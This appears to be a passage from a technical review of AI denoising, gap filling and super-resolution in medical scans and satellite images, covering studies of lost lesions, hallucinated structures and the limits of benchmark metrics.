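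No human readers assessed the benchmark's images, and 11 lesions are too few to rank the methods for lesions in general. Tuning every method for SSIM may also have disadvantaged the GANs. The researchers left diffusion models for later work.

### Small lesions in PET scans

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The scanner counts pairs of photons, so a smaller injection or a shorter scan gives fewer counts and a noisier image. Tumours often take up a lot of tracer, so they stand out from their surroundings more than most liver metastases do on CT. This contrast makes them easier to preserve during denoising, but a small lesion with low uptake can still be lost.

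How long a denoising network is trained can affect which structures it preserves. *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine* (Kaiser, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of five denoising networks by Wang and colleagues. In one example, after four passes through the training data, a small liver lesion was visible but brain structures were blurred. After 24 passes, the brain was sharp but excessive smoothing had removed the lesion.

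A likely reason is that the brain takes up far more of the usual tracer than the liver. A 5% error in a region ten times as bright adds 100 times as much to a squared-error loss as a 5% error in the dimmer one. Training can therefore keep reducing the overall loss by making the brain more accurate, even as the liver becomes less accurate. The example involves one lesion, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

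In *Lung lesion detectability*, a Swiss team (Faist, Gnesin and colleagues, 2025) tested a denoiser trained with squared error and an adversarial loss. They randomly discarded counts from scans of 49 patients to simulate 30%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the injected activity. Two physicians scored 141 lung lesions on each version from 0 (negative) to 3 (positive), and a third settled disagreements. Without denoising, the share of positive lesions was significantly lower than on the full scan at 10% activity and below, while with denoising it was significantly lower only at 5% and below. The researchers conclude that detectability held down to 30% activity without denoising and 10% with it.

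That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the share of positive lesions did not differ significantly between denoised and untreated images at the same activity, at any level. The two thresholds show where each series began to differ from its own full-activity scan, so they do not directly prove that denoising recovered lesions.

Denoising had a clearer effect on readers' confidence. Without it, the share of uncertain scores ("probably positive" or "probably negative") rose from 23% at full activity to 43% at 1%. With it, the share stayed roughly stable. At 1% activity, however, denoising did not help readers find more lesions. They called 33.3% of lesions positive with or without it, about half the share at full activity. In some small, faint lesions, the network had treated the remaining signal as noise and spread it into the background until the lesion disappeared.

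The researchers saw no false lesions, which is reassuring for a network with an adversarial loss. However, readers scored lesions they had already located on CT, so the test did not measure how well they would find lesions without it. The network had trained on scans of only 16 people, four of them scanned with the study's tracer, and never on data at 2% or 1% activity. Faist and colleagues expect training on lung lesions with this tracer to help.

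Other evidence for PET is also favourable. *The Current Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Positron Emission Tomography (PET) Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that after a CycleGAN-type GAN processed scans taken at one eighth of the dose, lesions were about as detectable as in full-dose scans. The GAN also preserved more detail than a non-adversarial network. Kaiser and colleagues describe a diffusion model by Yu and colleagues that made organs uniform while keeping small lesions sharp and visible, though it needed much more computation.

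Removing less noise can also be the better choice. *Image enhancement of whole-body oncology 18F-FDG PET scans using deep neural networks* compared smooth, standard and sharp versions of one denoiser. The sharp version removed the least noise and gave the most accurate values for peak lesion uptake. The researchers still chose the standard version for clinical evaluation, to balance preserving lesions with reducing background noise.

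### Training a denoiser to keep lesions detectable

If pixel error doesn't reward the preservation of lesions, a developer can add a term that does. Li, Li and Anastasio (2024), in *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, used the loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_p + λ · L_t

where L_p is the squared pixel error and L_t measures how badly a small detection program separates denoised images with a lesion from those without. A λ of 0 gives ordinary training, and values near 1 put almost all the weight on detection.

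The researchers trained a denoiser on squared error alone. They then attached the detection program to its output, froze all but the last few layers of the denoiser, and trained those layers together with the program. Their earlier work had suggested that most information about lesions is lost in the last layers, where the network combines many internal maps into one image. For their data, they added simulated low-dose noise to 100,000 patches of lung from CT scans, half of which contained an inserted nodule.

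Detection improved as λ rose, even with detection programs other than the one used in training. With three trainable layers and λ at 0.7, the pixel error rose by only 1.3%, from 1.344 to 1.361, and SSIM fell from 0.942 to 0.939. At 0.99, the pixel error rose by 57% and SSIM fell to 0.876.

The images also became blurrier as detection improved, so sharpness is a poor guide to how much information an image retains about a lesion. But the result raises doubts about whether a radiologist would benefit, because a program can exploit faint differences that a person can't see. Li and colleagues tested only programs, on simulated scans.

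The gain also depends on the task. Detection dropped significantly when the denoiser was trained for a simple task and tested on a more complex one, such as finding nodules at random positions after training on a fixed position. Hospital scans serve many purposes at once, and a denoiser tuned for lung nodules may not preserve a thin fracture.

### Radar speckle and hyperspectral noise

Satellite images pose the same problem with different kinds of noise. A radar satellite sends out pulses and records their echoes. Each pixel combines the echoes of many small reflectors, such as leaves or ripples, which reinforce or cancel one another at random. The resulting grain is called speckle. It multiplies the signal instead of adding to it:

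I = R · n

where I is the recorded intensity, R is the true reflectivity and n is a random factor with a mean of 1. In an unaveraged image, the standard deviation of n is also 1, so the noise is as strong as the signal. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which makes ordinary denoising methods easier to apply.

Speckle can closely resemble a point target such as a small boat. The chance that a pixel of calm sea exceeds k times the average brightness is e^(−k). In an image of a million such pixels, about 6,700 exceed five times the average and about 45 exceed ten times. A one-pixel boat five times brighter than the sea is therefore one bright dot among thousands, and a denoiser that removes all the dots also removes the boat.

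Simple averaging over a window of 3 by 3 pixels cuts speckle to a third, but it also reduces a one-pixel target at sea from ten times the background to twice the background. The target then stands three standard deviations above the sea instead of nine. A road one pixel wide keeps more of its contrast because it fills three of the nine pixels. Averaging nine pixels along the road would preserve its contrast entirely, and the same applies to a straight edge. Methods that adapt to direction can therefore protect edges and thin lines much better than isolated points.

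The choice of training target can add to the risk. No radar image of this kind is free of speckle, so one substitute for a clean target is the average of many images of the same place on different dates. Buildings and roads remain in such an average, but a boat present on only one date nearly vanishes. A network trained to reproduce the average from a single date's image would learn to remove boats along with the speckle.

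A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow color bands. Each band receives little light and is therefore noisy, but neighboring bands usually look alike, so a denoiser can combine them. This works well for a field boundary that appears in every band, but less well for a mineral that absorbs light in only one. Averaging five bands, for example, shrinks a 10% dip in one of them to 2% but reduces independent noise only by a factor of about 2.2, which leaves the dip less than half as distinct from the noise as before.

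Denoising can also erase rare materials. Many hyperspectral denoisers represent every pixel as a mixture of a few common spectra and discard the remainder as noise. A material found in ten pixels out of a million contributes almost nothing to the variation across the image, so its spectrum may be left out. The denoised bands can look clean and score well on average even though the ten pixels now match their surroundings.

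## Filling in missing measurements and missing pixels

A denoiser starts with a noisy value at every pixel. In gap filling, some of the data is missing, and the location of the gap determines where errors can appear. Each measurement in an MRI or CT scan affects the whole image, so a wrong guess for a skipped measurement can cause errors anywhere. When a cloud covers part of a satellite image, the gap has a known outline, and the model infers only the pixels inside it because those outside are still measured.

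### Skipped measurements in MRI and CT

If an MRI scanner measures only every fourth line of the Fourier transform, the image folds onto itself, and each pixel contains the sum of the values at four places a quarter of the image apart.

Scanners can partly undo this folding because they receive the signal through many coils around the body. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so coil c records its own mixture of the four places:

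p_c = s_c(r₁)·x(r₁) + s_c(r₂)·x(r₂) + s_c(r₃)·x(r₃) + s_c(r₄)·x(r₄)

where x is the true brightness at each place and s_c is the coil's sensitivity there. A head coil with 20 channels gives 20 such equations for four unknowns. This technique, parallel imaging, is older than AI reconstruction, and its price is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to

SNR = SNR₀ / (g·√R)

where SNR₀ is the ratio for a full scan, R is the acceleration factor and g, which is at least 1, grows when the coils' sensitivities are too alike. At fourfold acceleration, the noise is therefore at least twice as strong relative to the signal.

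*The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller et al., 2025) reports that commercial AI products typically allow twofold to fourfold acceleration and are most often used to reduce noise. At higher acceleration factors, or with few coils, the equations no longer reliably separate signals from different places, so the model has to rely more on what it learned from other scans.

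A CT scanner measures X-ray absorption along many lines from many angles. The view from each angle supplies one line through the centre of the slice's Fourier transform. These lines spread apart like spokes, so the gaps between them widen as spatial frequency rises. With n evenly spaced views of a body part D mm wide, the data fully determine the image only up to about n/(πD) cycles per mm. For a head 200 mm wide, 1,000 views reach 1.6 cycles per mm. Sparse-view CT, which reduces the radiation dose by taking fewer views, might use 100. This lowers the limit to 0.16 cycles per mm, a period of about 6 mm, and causes streaks across the whole slice in a conventional reconstruction.

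Many reconstruction networks alternate between the measurements and learned corrections. A typical step is

x_(k+1) = x_k − λ_k · Aᴴ(A·x_k − y) − R_k(x_k)

Here A applies the coil sensitivities, the Fourier transform and the sampling mask to the current image x_k, and Aᴴ turns the difference between the result and the measured data y back into an image. The first correction therefore moves x_k closer to the data. The second, R_k, is a convolutional network that removes what looks like noise or folding. Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product used in much of the clinical evidence, alternates between these corrections for a fixed number of steps, as Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*. Its training set contained more than 25,000 fully sampled slices from volunteers. It is neither a GAN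 nor a diffusion model, but it also has to fill in missing measurements.

A diffusion model trained on complete scans can fill in the skipped lines without further training. After each denoising step, the procedure replaces the model's values on the measured lines with the recorded ones and adds the amount of noise appropriate to that step. A detail whose waves fall mainly on the skipped lines can still appear or disappear without conflicting with the measurements.

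### Lesions that disappear at high acceleration

In a study by Delfino and colleagues, a simulated brain lesion disappeared at eightfold acceleration with both the conventional method and the U-Net, so the likely cause was too little information in the data rather than the network. They note that the U-Net's image would still have passed a visual quality rating, and that only a test for the lesion's presence would have revealed the problem.

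Iagaru and colleagues ran a similar test with real anatomy. They took details from one brain scan, such as blood vessels or a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain), and pasted them into another, keeping only the part that an eightfold scan would barely register. The edited scans still looked realistic. A U-Net reconstructed them almost as if nothing had been added, omitting the cyst and the extra vessels, so a patient who really had that cyst would have received a scan without it. When the researchers removed vessels instead, the network's reconstruction still showed them.

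Much of a tumour-like mass, by contrast, did show up in the measurement, so a model that agreed with the data could not have invented it in a healthy brain. Eightfold scanning is also less ambiguous in a hospital than in this experiment, which simulated a single receiver coil and so left out the extra equations that a coil array provides.

Larger lesions remain visible in much faster scans. In a series of brain images that Haller and colleagues reproduce, abnormalities disappeared mainly at acceleration factors above 24, and even large, aggressive tumours may disappear at factors approaching 100. A single "safe" acceleration factor would therefore be of little use unless it were given with the lesion's size and contrast and the number of coils.

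Invented structures are an older problem in this field. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed images from incomplete multi-coil data, with fully sampled scans as the references. Iagaru and colleagues note that the challenge's report described hallucinations even among the highest-ranked entries. Those models are now six years old, but their high rankings didn't rule out false anatomy.

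### False findings with commercial reconstruction

False structures have also appeared in clinical scans. Delfino and colleagues summarize the case of a 30-year-old man who had an MRI scan of his right hip after an injection of contrast agent into the joint. The images, reconstructed with neural networks, falsely showed cartilage coming away from the bone and widespread cartilage defects. The original case report, *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI*, concerned Deep Resolve Boost. This single case shows that a false finding can look like a specific, treatable injury, but not how common such errors are.

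In a study of Deep Resolve Boost in brain imaging, Hakim and colleagues found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, compared with standard scans, and more pronounced artifacts in 27.3%. A sequence is one series of images with a particular contrast, so these are not percentages of patients or lesions. Iagaru and colleagues quote the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but "artifact" is a much broader term than "hallucination" and includes ripples and noise patterns that no radiologist would take for disease.

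The 84.8% is therefore not a rate of invented lesions. In the same study, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and at least as good as on the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. But anatomical outlines were worse in the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum, and some of the new artifacts could have misled a reader. In two patients, abnormal signals in the temporal lobes resembled disease, but other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

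Haller and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check because a structure that appears on only one slice or in only one type of image is more likely to be an artifact. The check works less well for lost detail, because nothing on the image prompts a radiologist to look for a lesion that is missing from it. In one of their examples, a standard scan showed probable micrometastases in the brain, a follow-up scan with a commercial AI method did not, and a later standard scan showed them again. The radiologists had ruled out small differences in slice position as the cause. On the AI scan alone, the metastases would have appeared to be gone. In another patient, roughly fivefold acceleration shortened one sequence from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds and made several small white-matter lesions fainter.

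Faster scans can also mislead for reasons unrelated to AI. An accelerated scan of a lower spine showed uneven signal inside the spinal canal that could have been mistaken for a tumour, but a standard scan several days later was normal. Haller and colleagues suspect that the shortened sequence changed the signal from flowing spinal fluid.

They think hallucinations are probably rare at twofold to fourfold acceleration, but acknowledge that few studies have looked for them. They also write that no hallucinations have been reported with commercial tools used under recommended protocols. That is hard to reconcile with the hip case, unless the scan departed from the recommended settings.

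### Shorter scans with similar quality

Most comparisons of AI-accelerated and conventional MRI have been favourable to AI. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, covering the brain, spine and other parts of the head and neck. The AI versions took 54 seconds on average, and the conventional ones took 111. Four neuroradiologists viewed each pair side by side without knowing which was which, and rated it on a scale where 3 meant no preference and 5 a strong preference for AI. The average was 3.56 overall and 3.07 for artifacts, and the artifact score was not significantly different from no preference. Agreement between the readers was poor, so Lyo and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. But the readers rated appearance and did not search for lesions.

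Altmann and colleagues came closer to testing diagnosis in a study of 211 people with suspected stroke, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that accelerated and conventional scans were interchangeable on most measures, and that readers had more confidence in the accelerated images.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies. In studies of accelerated T2-weighted imaging, the main anatomical sequence, scan times fell to between 13% and 64% of the original with no loss in measured image quality. Only six studies of that sequence examined a clinical task. Radiologists performed about as well with a threefold faster scan on tumours in the inner part of the gland, but results for cancer that had spread beyond the prostate were mixed. Detection programs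 trained on conventional images did worse on AI-reconstructed ones because the reconstruction had created a distribution shift, even where people noticed little difference.

Sharper images may not make lesions easier to find either. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, both readers generally rated AI-reconstructed MRI scans of the eye sockets as sharper. However, they disagreed about whether detail inside the tissues was clearer, and their confidence in detecting abnormalities did not change.

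Ruff and colleagues compared conventional and AI-reconstructed MRI for detecting brain tumour left after surgery. They scanned 33 patients within 48 hours of the operation, first with conventional sequences at twofold acceleration and then with Deep Resolve Boost, the AI method, at fourfold. Four specialists looked for residual tumour on each set separately. On 1.5-tesla scans, the neurosurgeon found tumour only on the AI images in four cases, the radiation oncologist in two, the neuro-oncologist in one and the neuroradiologist in none. On 3-tesla scans, the neurosurgeon did so in one case and the other readers in none. No reader found residual tumour only on the conventional images.

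The extra findings could be real tumour that the noisier images hid, or postoperative changes that the AI images made look like tumour. The study included no independent check of which they were. At 1.5 tesla, some of the disagreement may also come from the type of T1-weighted sequence, which differed between the conventional and AI protocols because Deep Resolve Boost did not support the usual one. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the conventional and AI images averaged more than 0.98 for every sequence type, so the disagreement between readings could not have been predicted from SSIM.

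Surgeons sometimes take MRI scans during brain operations, which is harder because the coils have to fit around the opening in the skull. Ottesen, Storas and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based Intraoperative MRI reconstruction*, trained a network on ordinary fastMRI brain scans and tested it on scans from 40 such operations. One neuroradiologist preferred the network's images to conventional compressed-sensing reconstructions in 33 cases, and another did in 39. The neurosurgeon preferred the network's images in eight cases and the conventional ones in 18. Ottesen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the surgeon's focus on how much tumour remained.

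The surgeon also identified three cases with troubling artifacts. In two of them, the network's images had lost signal in the area of the resection, the part the surgeon most needed to see. Such failures were rare. The raw data in that area were very noisy or weak, and the network, unlike the conventional method, did not correct for the coils' low sensitivity at a distance.

Small shifts in brightness can also bias measurements without changing a visual diagnosis. Haller and colleagues cite a study of multiple sclerosis in which total brain volume measured 0.9% smaller, and the thalamus 4% larger, on accelerated scans than on standard ones. Healthy adults lose about 1% of their brain volume a year, so switching from standard to accelerated scans between two visits could be mistaken for a year of shrinkage.

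### Clouds and failed sensor lines

To fill a cloud gap in a satellite image, software first marks the cloudy pixels and the clouds' shadows. The filling model treats every unmarked pixel as a true record of the ground, so a missed shadow can cause errors in the filled image. Thin cloud lets some light from the surface reach the sensor, so recovering the surface resembles denoising. Thick cloud blocks that light completely, so the missing information has to come from another source.

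Nearby pixels can help extend a road or a field boundary into a gap if it continues in the same direction. Toward the middle of a large cloud, the surrounding pixels indicate little beyond the general type of landscape. A clear image from another date shows the real layout of the place, but not what changed between the two dates.

Radar passes through cloud and can record the ground at nearly the same time as the cloudy optical image. The radar signal depends on the roughness, moisture and shape of a surface rather than its color, so the model has to infer the color from training examples. Images from Sentinel-1, the radar mission often paired with Sentinel-2, commonly have 10 m pixels but a resolution of about 20 m, and they contain speckle, so they are only weak evidence about a road one pixel wide.

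Failed sensors leave gaps with more regular shapes. In 2003, Landsat 7 lost the mechanism that compensated for its forward motion during scanning, and its later images lack about 22% of their pixels. The missing data form stripes that widen toward the edges of the image, where they reach about 14 pixels, or 420 m. A model can easily reconnect a road that crosses a stripe, but the image contains no evidence of a road that lies entirely inside one.

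The stripes fall in slightly different places on each pass, so images from other dates can fill many of them. If the stripes' positions were random, combining two dates would leave about 5% of the pixels empty, and three would leave about 1%. Where the land changes slowly, this simple method may be more trustworthy than a generative model, because it inserts real measurements of the same place.

A cloud-removal GAN turns a cloudy image, often combined with radar data or images from earlier dates, into one clear image. A diffusion model can produce several fillings of the same gap. If a road takes a different route in each, the data do not determine the route. Agreement between the fillings is weaker evidence that the data determine it, since all the fillings may reflect the same bias learned in training.

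### Changes since the last clear image

Earlier images are the best guide to roads and field boundaries but a poor guide to recent events. Suppose farmers harvest 1% of a region's remaining fields each day. Ten days after the last clear image, a model that copies that image into the gap will show 90% of the fields correctly but miss every harvest since then. After 30 days, it will show 26% of the fields incorrectly. Such copying can score well on average while missing the changes that people monitoring harvests, floods or forest clearing need to detect.

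Radar helps when an event changes the surface, as harvesting a crop usually does. A clear image taken afterwards can show that a harvest happened, but not whether it happened before or after the cloudy date.

Standard test data have a related weakness. SEN12MS-CR, a widely used benchmark, groups a cloudy Sentinel-2 image with a Sentinel-1 radar image and a clear Sentinel-2 image of the same place from another date. The clear image serves as the reference, but the ground may have changed between the two dates. If a farmer cut a crop after the cloudy image and before the clear one, a model that correctly restores the crop scores worse than one that shows stubble. Researchers can avoid this by placing artificial clouds on a clear image, but real clouds have thin edges and shadows that are hard to imitate.

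Averaging over the whole image can also inflate the score. If clouds cover a tenth of the pixels and the model copies the rest without error, the average squared error is a tenth of the error under the clouds, which adds 10 dB to the PSNR. Scoring only the filled pixels solves that problem, but a model can still leave out fine structures with little effect on the score. For example, a road one pixel wide makes up 1% of a square gap 100 pixels across. A more direct test would be to map the roads and field edges in both the filled image and the reference, then compare the two maps.

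Some cloud-removal networks output a measure of uncertainty with each pixel. One way to train them is to have the network predict a value μ and a spread σ that together minimize

L = ½ · log σ² + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

where x is the reference value. A wrong prediction costs less if σ is large, but the first term penalizes a σ that is larger than necessary. If a field's brightness could equally well be 0.2 (uncut) or 0.6 (harvested), the best answer is μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. The value is wrong in both cases, but the large spread warns the user. It doesn't reveal that there are two distinct possibilities, or that the whole field would switch from one to the other together. The network also learns σ from its training examples, so it may report a small spread over a flooded field if those examples contained no floods.

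### Filling in regions of a medical scan

Filling in part of a medical image can be useful even when the result is known to be false. On a common type of MRI scan, multiple sclerosis lesions appear as dark spots in the white matter, and software that measures brain volume may count them as grey matter. In a brain with 600 ml of grey matter, 6 ml of misclassified lesions would add 1% to the grey matter measurement. Lesion-filling programs therefore replace the spots with values typical of healthy white matter before the software measures the brain.

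The filled scan is used for measurement, not as a picture of the patient, so small errors in texture matter little. Errors in the outline of the patch matter more. If the outline crosses into the cortex, the program may replace real grey matter, and if it leaves out part of a lesion, the original error remains. Generative models can fill larger regions, such as a tumour, so that programs designed for normal brains can process the scan. The result is a plausible healthy brain, not evidence of how the patient's brain looked before the tumour grew.

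Metal implants cause a gap that combines both problems. A hip replacement absorbs so much of the X-ray beam in CT that the rays through it carry little usable signal, and the resulting errors spread across the image as streaks. A common correction has four steps:

1. The software locates the metal in a first, streaky reconstruction.
2. It works out which rays passed through the metal and discards their values.
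3. It fills in those values from neighbouring rays or with a trained network.
4. It reconstructs the slice again and puts the metal back.

The gap is a known patch in the raw data, but a poor filling can still create new streaks or shadows anywhere in the slice. Tissue close to the implant is the most exposed. For a round implant of radius a, the share of rays through a point at distance r from its centre that also hit the metal is

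(2/π) · arcsin(a/r)

An implant 20 mm across blocks 46% of the rays through a point 5 mm from its surface and 13% of those through a point 40 mm away. A network can fill in the missing measurements smoothly enough to remove the streaks, but the bone right beside the implant, where doctors look for loosening or infection, still has the fewest real measurements.

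## Super-resolution of satellite images and medical scans

Super-resolution has to estimate detail missing within every pixel, whereas a cloud or a metal implant leaves a gap in one part of an image. The detail is missing because the instrument recorded a single value for an area larger than the structures of interest.

### Sixteen values from one

In a fourfold enlargement, one 10 m Sentinel-2 pixel becomes 16 pixels of 2.5 m. If the sensor averages the light within its pixel, the measurement fixes the average of the 16 values and leaves 15 of them free. Suppose four of the 16 pixels are bright roof and the rest are dark soil. They can be arranged in 1,820 ways with the same average. Most of these are unrealistic because roofs are compact, but even a square shed 5 m wide could be in nine positions. In a tenfold enlargement, one pixel becomes 100, and the same shed has 36 possible positions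 on the 1 m grid. A real sensor also collects some light from beyond the pixel's edge, so a slightly brighter neighbouring pixel may show which side the shed is on.

Super-resolution GANs and diffusion models learn to fill in detail from pairs of coarse and fine images. If a shed could be in any of nine positions in the fine image, a model trained only to minimise squared pixel error produces a blur that averages all nine, with at most four ninths of the roof's contrast. A GAN's adversarial term favours one sharp shed, which may be in the wrong place, and a diffusion model may put the shed in a different place on each run.

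Some models combine the two methods. The satellite model of Donike and colleagues generates images by diffusion, but they trained the autoencoder that turns its output into pixels partly against a discriminator:

L = λ₁·L_WD + λ₂·L_MAE + λ₃·L_GAN + λ₄·L_LPIPS

Here L_WD keeps the compressed images statistically well behaved, L_MAE is the absolute pixel error, L_LPIPS is the distance between two images in the features of a trained network, and L_GAN is the adversarial term. Because the loss includes an adversarial term, faults that come from adversarial training could also occur in a diffusion model of this kind.

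### Artificial pairs and pairs from two sensors

No satellite takes both a coarse and a fine image of the same place. Developers can make the coarse image by blurring and shrinking a fine one, or they can pair images from two sensors.

Artificial pairs line up perfectly, so every difference between the two images is detail that the model should add. But the blur, noise and color follow a formula, and a real sensor may not. Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025), in *DiffFuSR*, tried to narrow this gap for a Sentinel-2 diffusion model. They started from aerial photographs taken for NAIP, a US government program, and adjusted each color channel by

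x′ = k · (x/k)^(1/γ)

where k is the maximum brightness and γ comes from comparing NAIP photographs with Sentinel-2 images of the same places. They then blurred each photograph by a random amount, shrank it and added random noise, so that the model would learn to handle blur it had not met before. When they left out the color adjustment, the average brightness error on real Sentinel-2 images rose from 0.0024 to 0.0038.

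Pairs from two sensors contain real blur and noise, but also differences that have nothing to do with resolution:

- **Date.** If builders put up a house between the two images, the model learns to turn bare plots into houses.
- **Angle.** A satellite looking 20° away from vertical sees the roof of a 30 m building about 11 m from its base.
- **Color.** The sensors respond to different wavelengths, and haze and sunlight vary from day to day.
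- **Alignment.** An error of half a Sentinel-2 pixel moves every edge by two pixels in a 2.5 m image. A pixel loss then rewards blurred edges, because the model can't predict the shift.

For these reasons, Donike and colleagues rejected an existing dataset of image pairs from two sensors. They trained their model on 500,000 ordinary photographs, then on 250,000 Sentinel-2 images paired with downsampled copies, and finally on more than 300,000 artificial pairs made from NAIP photographs. The model still did worse on real Sentinel-2 images than on artificial ones. They suspect this is partly because the NAIP photographs show American farms and towns.

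In *Mind the Gap*, Kopeć, Jabłońska and colleagues (2026) compared training on artificial and real image pairs. They trained five kinds of diffusion model with the same network on images from PlanetScope, a commercial satellite system with 3 m pixels. One version of each model learned from PlanetScope images paired with shrunken copies, and the other from PlanetScope images paired with real Sentinel-2 images of the same places. The images in each test pair were taken no more than 15 days apart. Models trained on artificial pairs did much worse when given real Sentinel-2 images, while those trained on real pairs were hard to train and coped poorly with the differences between the sensors. Real pairs are therefore a better test than artificial ones, but training on them doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

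### Real detail from repeated images

A single-image method takes all its fine detail from training examples. A multi-image method combines several images of the same place, with the pixel grid in a slightly different position on the ground in each. If the grid shifts by 5 m, a pixel that contained a whole shed may now contain half of it or none, so comparing the measured pixel values narrows down the shed's position.

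This works only for detail that the sensor records at all. A pixel of width w that averages the light evenly keeps this fraction of the contrast of a striped pattern with period P:

|sin(πw/P) / (πw/P)|

A 10 m pixel preserves 64% of the contrast of a pattern that repeats every 20 m, 41% at 15 m, 19% at 12 m and none at 10 m. For finer patterns it never preserves more than 22%, and the optics reduce the contrast further. Combining shifted images can therefore recover some real detail below the 20 m limit of a single image, but hardly any of the finest patterns that a 2.5 m grid can show. The method also requires the ground to stay the same between images and the software to work out the shifts accurately.

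In *Super-Resolving Any Place on Earth*, Jyhne, Igel and colleagues (2026) estimate the shifts between images and the sharper image together, without high-resolution training images. Their method improved results at up to eightfold enlargement, though the tests used simulated series of satellite images and photographs from handheld cameras.

### Land cover in Hanoi

Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, combined the two approaches in SEN4X, which turns eight Sentinel-2 images into one with 2.5 m pixels. SEN4X first merges the images pair by pair, using the small shifts caused by positioning errors. A larger network then adds detail learned from Pléiades Neo, a commercial satellite system with 1.2 m pixels. The researchers trained SEN4X on real paired Sentinel-2 and Pléiades Neo images of Hanoi, Vietnam.

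To test whether the added detail was useful, they trained a separate program on the Pléiades Neo images to sort pixels into seven types of land cover. They ran it on the output of each super-resolution method for parts of the city they had kept out of training. The table includes mean IoU (intersection over union), which divides the area correctly assigned to a class by the total area that either the map or the reference assigns to it, then averages over the classes.

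| Image given to the program | Sentinel-2 images used | PSNR (dB) | Mean IoU (%) | Building pixels found (%) | Grassland pixels found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades Neo | none | – | 66.3 | 91.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain interpolation | 1 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 | 76.4 |
| Swin2SR | 1 | 16.4 | 48.9 | 66.7 | 47.2 |
| HighResNet | 8 | 17.0 | 38.7 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| ESRGAN | 8 | 16.6 | 49.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 |
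| SEN4X | 8 | 16.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 34.3 |

SEN4X gave the best maps overall, but the program still missed nearly a third of the building pixels and about two thirds of the grassland. On real high-resolution images, it missed 9% of the building pixels. HighResNet had the highest PSNR and the worst maps of the trained methods, probably because PSNR favours its smooth images. It is also the smallest network, so its poor result is weak evidence against multi-image methods in general.

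SEN4X scored 2.7 points higher than Swin2SR in mean IoU, probably because of the extra images it uses. Sub-pixel shifts between the images may not be the only reason they helped, since combining eight images also reduces noise and fills in cloudy pixels.

The large gain over plain interpolation is harder to interpret, because the program had learned only from sharp images and was bound to do badly on blurred ones. Retnanto and colleagues argue that training a program to make the maps directly from Sentinel-2 images would work less well, but they did not test this. They also left out pixels at the boundaries between classes, where super-resolution matters most. The experiment shows that super-resolution made these images more useful to a program built for sharp images, but not how much new information about Hanoi the added detail contained.

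### How OpenSR-test sorts errors

PSNR can't distinguish a model that leaves out a road from one that draws a road where there is none. Aybar and colleagues designed OpenSR-test, a benchmark for Sentinel-2 super-resolution, to tell these errors apart. It compares model outputs with sharper images taken on the same day by another sensor.

The benchmark first measures consistency by shrinking the output back to 10 m resolution and comparing its brightness, color and alignment with the original image. A separate score, called synthesis, measures how much fine detail the model added, whether or not that detail is correct.

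To judge whether the detail is correct, OpenSR-test compares three images at the fine scale: the output (SR), the sharp reference (HR) and a plain enlargement of the Sentinel-2 image (LR). Two ratios describe each pixel:

d_om = |SR − LR| / |HR − LR|

d_im = |SR − HR| / |HR − LR|

With H = d_im + d_om − 1, three scores follow:

- omission = d_om + d_im · (1 − e^(−0.8H))
- improvement = d_im + d_om · (1 − e^(−0.8H))
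- hallucination = e^(−0.4 · d_im · d_om)

Each pixel goes into the category with the lowest score. For example, if the plain enlargement has a brightness of 0.30 and the reference 0.40, an output of 0.31 counts as omission because the model has hardly changed the pixel. An output of 0.38 counts as improvement. Outputs of 0.25 and 0.55 both count as hallucination, because 0.25 is a move away from the reference and 0.55 goes far past it.

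Hallucination here means any large departure from both the plain enlargement and the reference, whether or not it creates a false object. The ratios exaggerate small errors in flat areas. If the plain enlargement is 0.30 and the reference is 0.31, an output of 0.33 counts as hallucination, although it is only 0.02 from the reference. The output of 0.38 in the earlier example was equally close to its reference but counted as improvement. Three remote-sensing experts agreed on the constants 0.8 and 0.4, so these partly reflect their judgment.

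In the first results, the two generative models hallucinated more than SuperImage, a non-generative model, but SuperImage added about half as much fine detail and omitted more. Sarmad and colleagues later tested more models. The table shows each category's percentage, measured first by pixel brightness and then by LPIPS.

| Model | Hallucination, brightness | Omission, brightness | Improvement, brightness | Hallucination, LPIPS | Improvement, LPIPS |
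|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satlas (GAN) | 80 | 11 | 9 | 60 | 34 |
| SR4RS (generative) | 73 | 16 | 11 | 34 | 47 |
| SuperImage (non-generative) | 20 | 63 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| OpenSR model (latent diffusion) | 34 | 46 | 20 | 6 | 27 |
| DiffFuSR (diffusion) | 46 | 35 | 19 | 11 | 54 |

The OpenSR model is probably the one by Donike and colleagues. Measured by brightness, it and DiffFuSR improved about the same share of pixels, but DiffFuSR left out less and hallucinated more. Measured by LPIPS, which tolerates small shifts in texture better, DiffFuSR improved twice as much as the OpenSR model. DiffFuSR had the best average rank, though it did not have the lowest hallucination score by either measure.

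Satlas did very badly, but its results aren't a fair test of GANs. Its developers built it to combine several images, whereas Donike and colleagues ran it on single images and could not tell whether its faults came from the model or from how they had used it. When Chen and colleagues retrained a Satlas model on their own image pairs, it had the best LPIPS and FID of the methods they compared with theirs.

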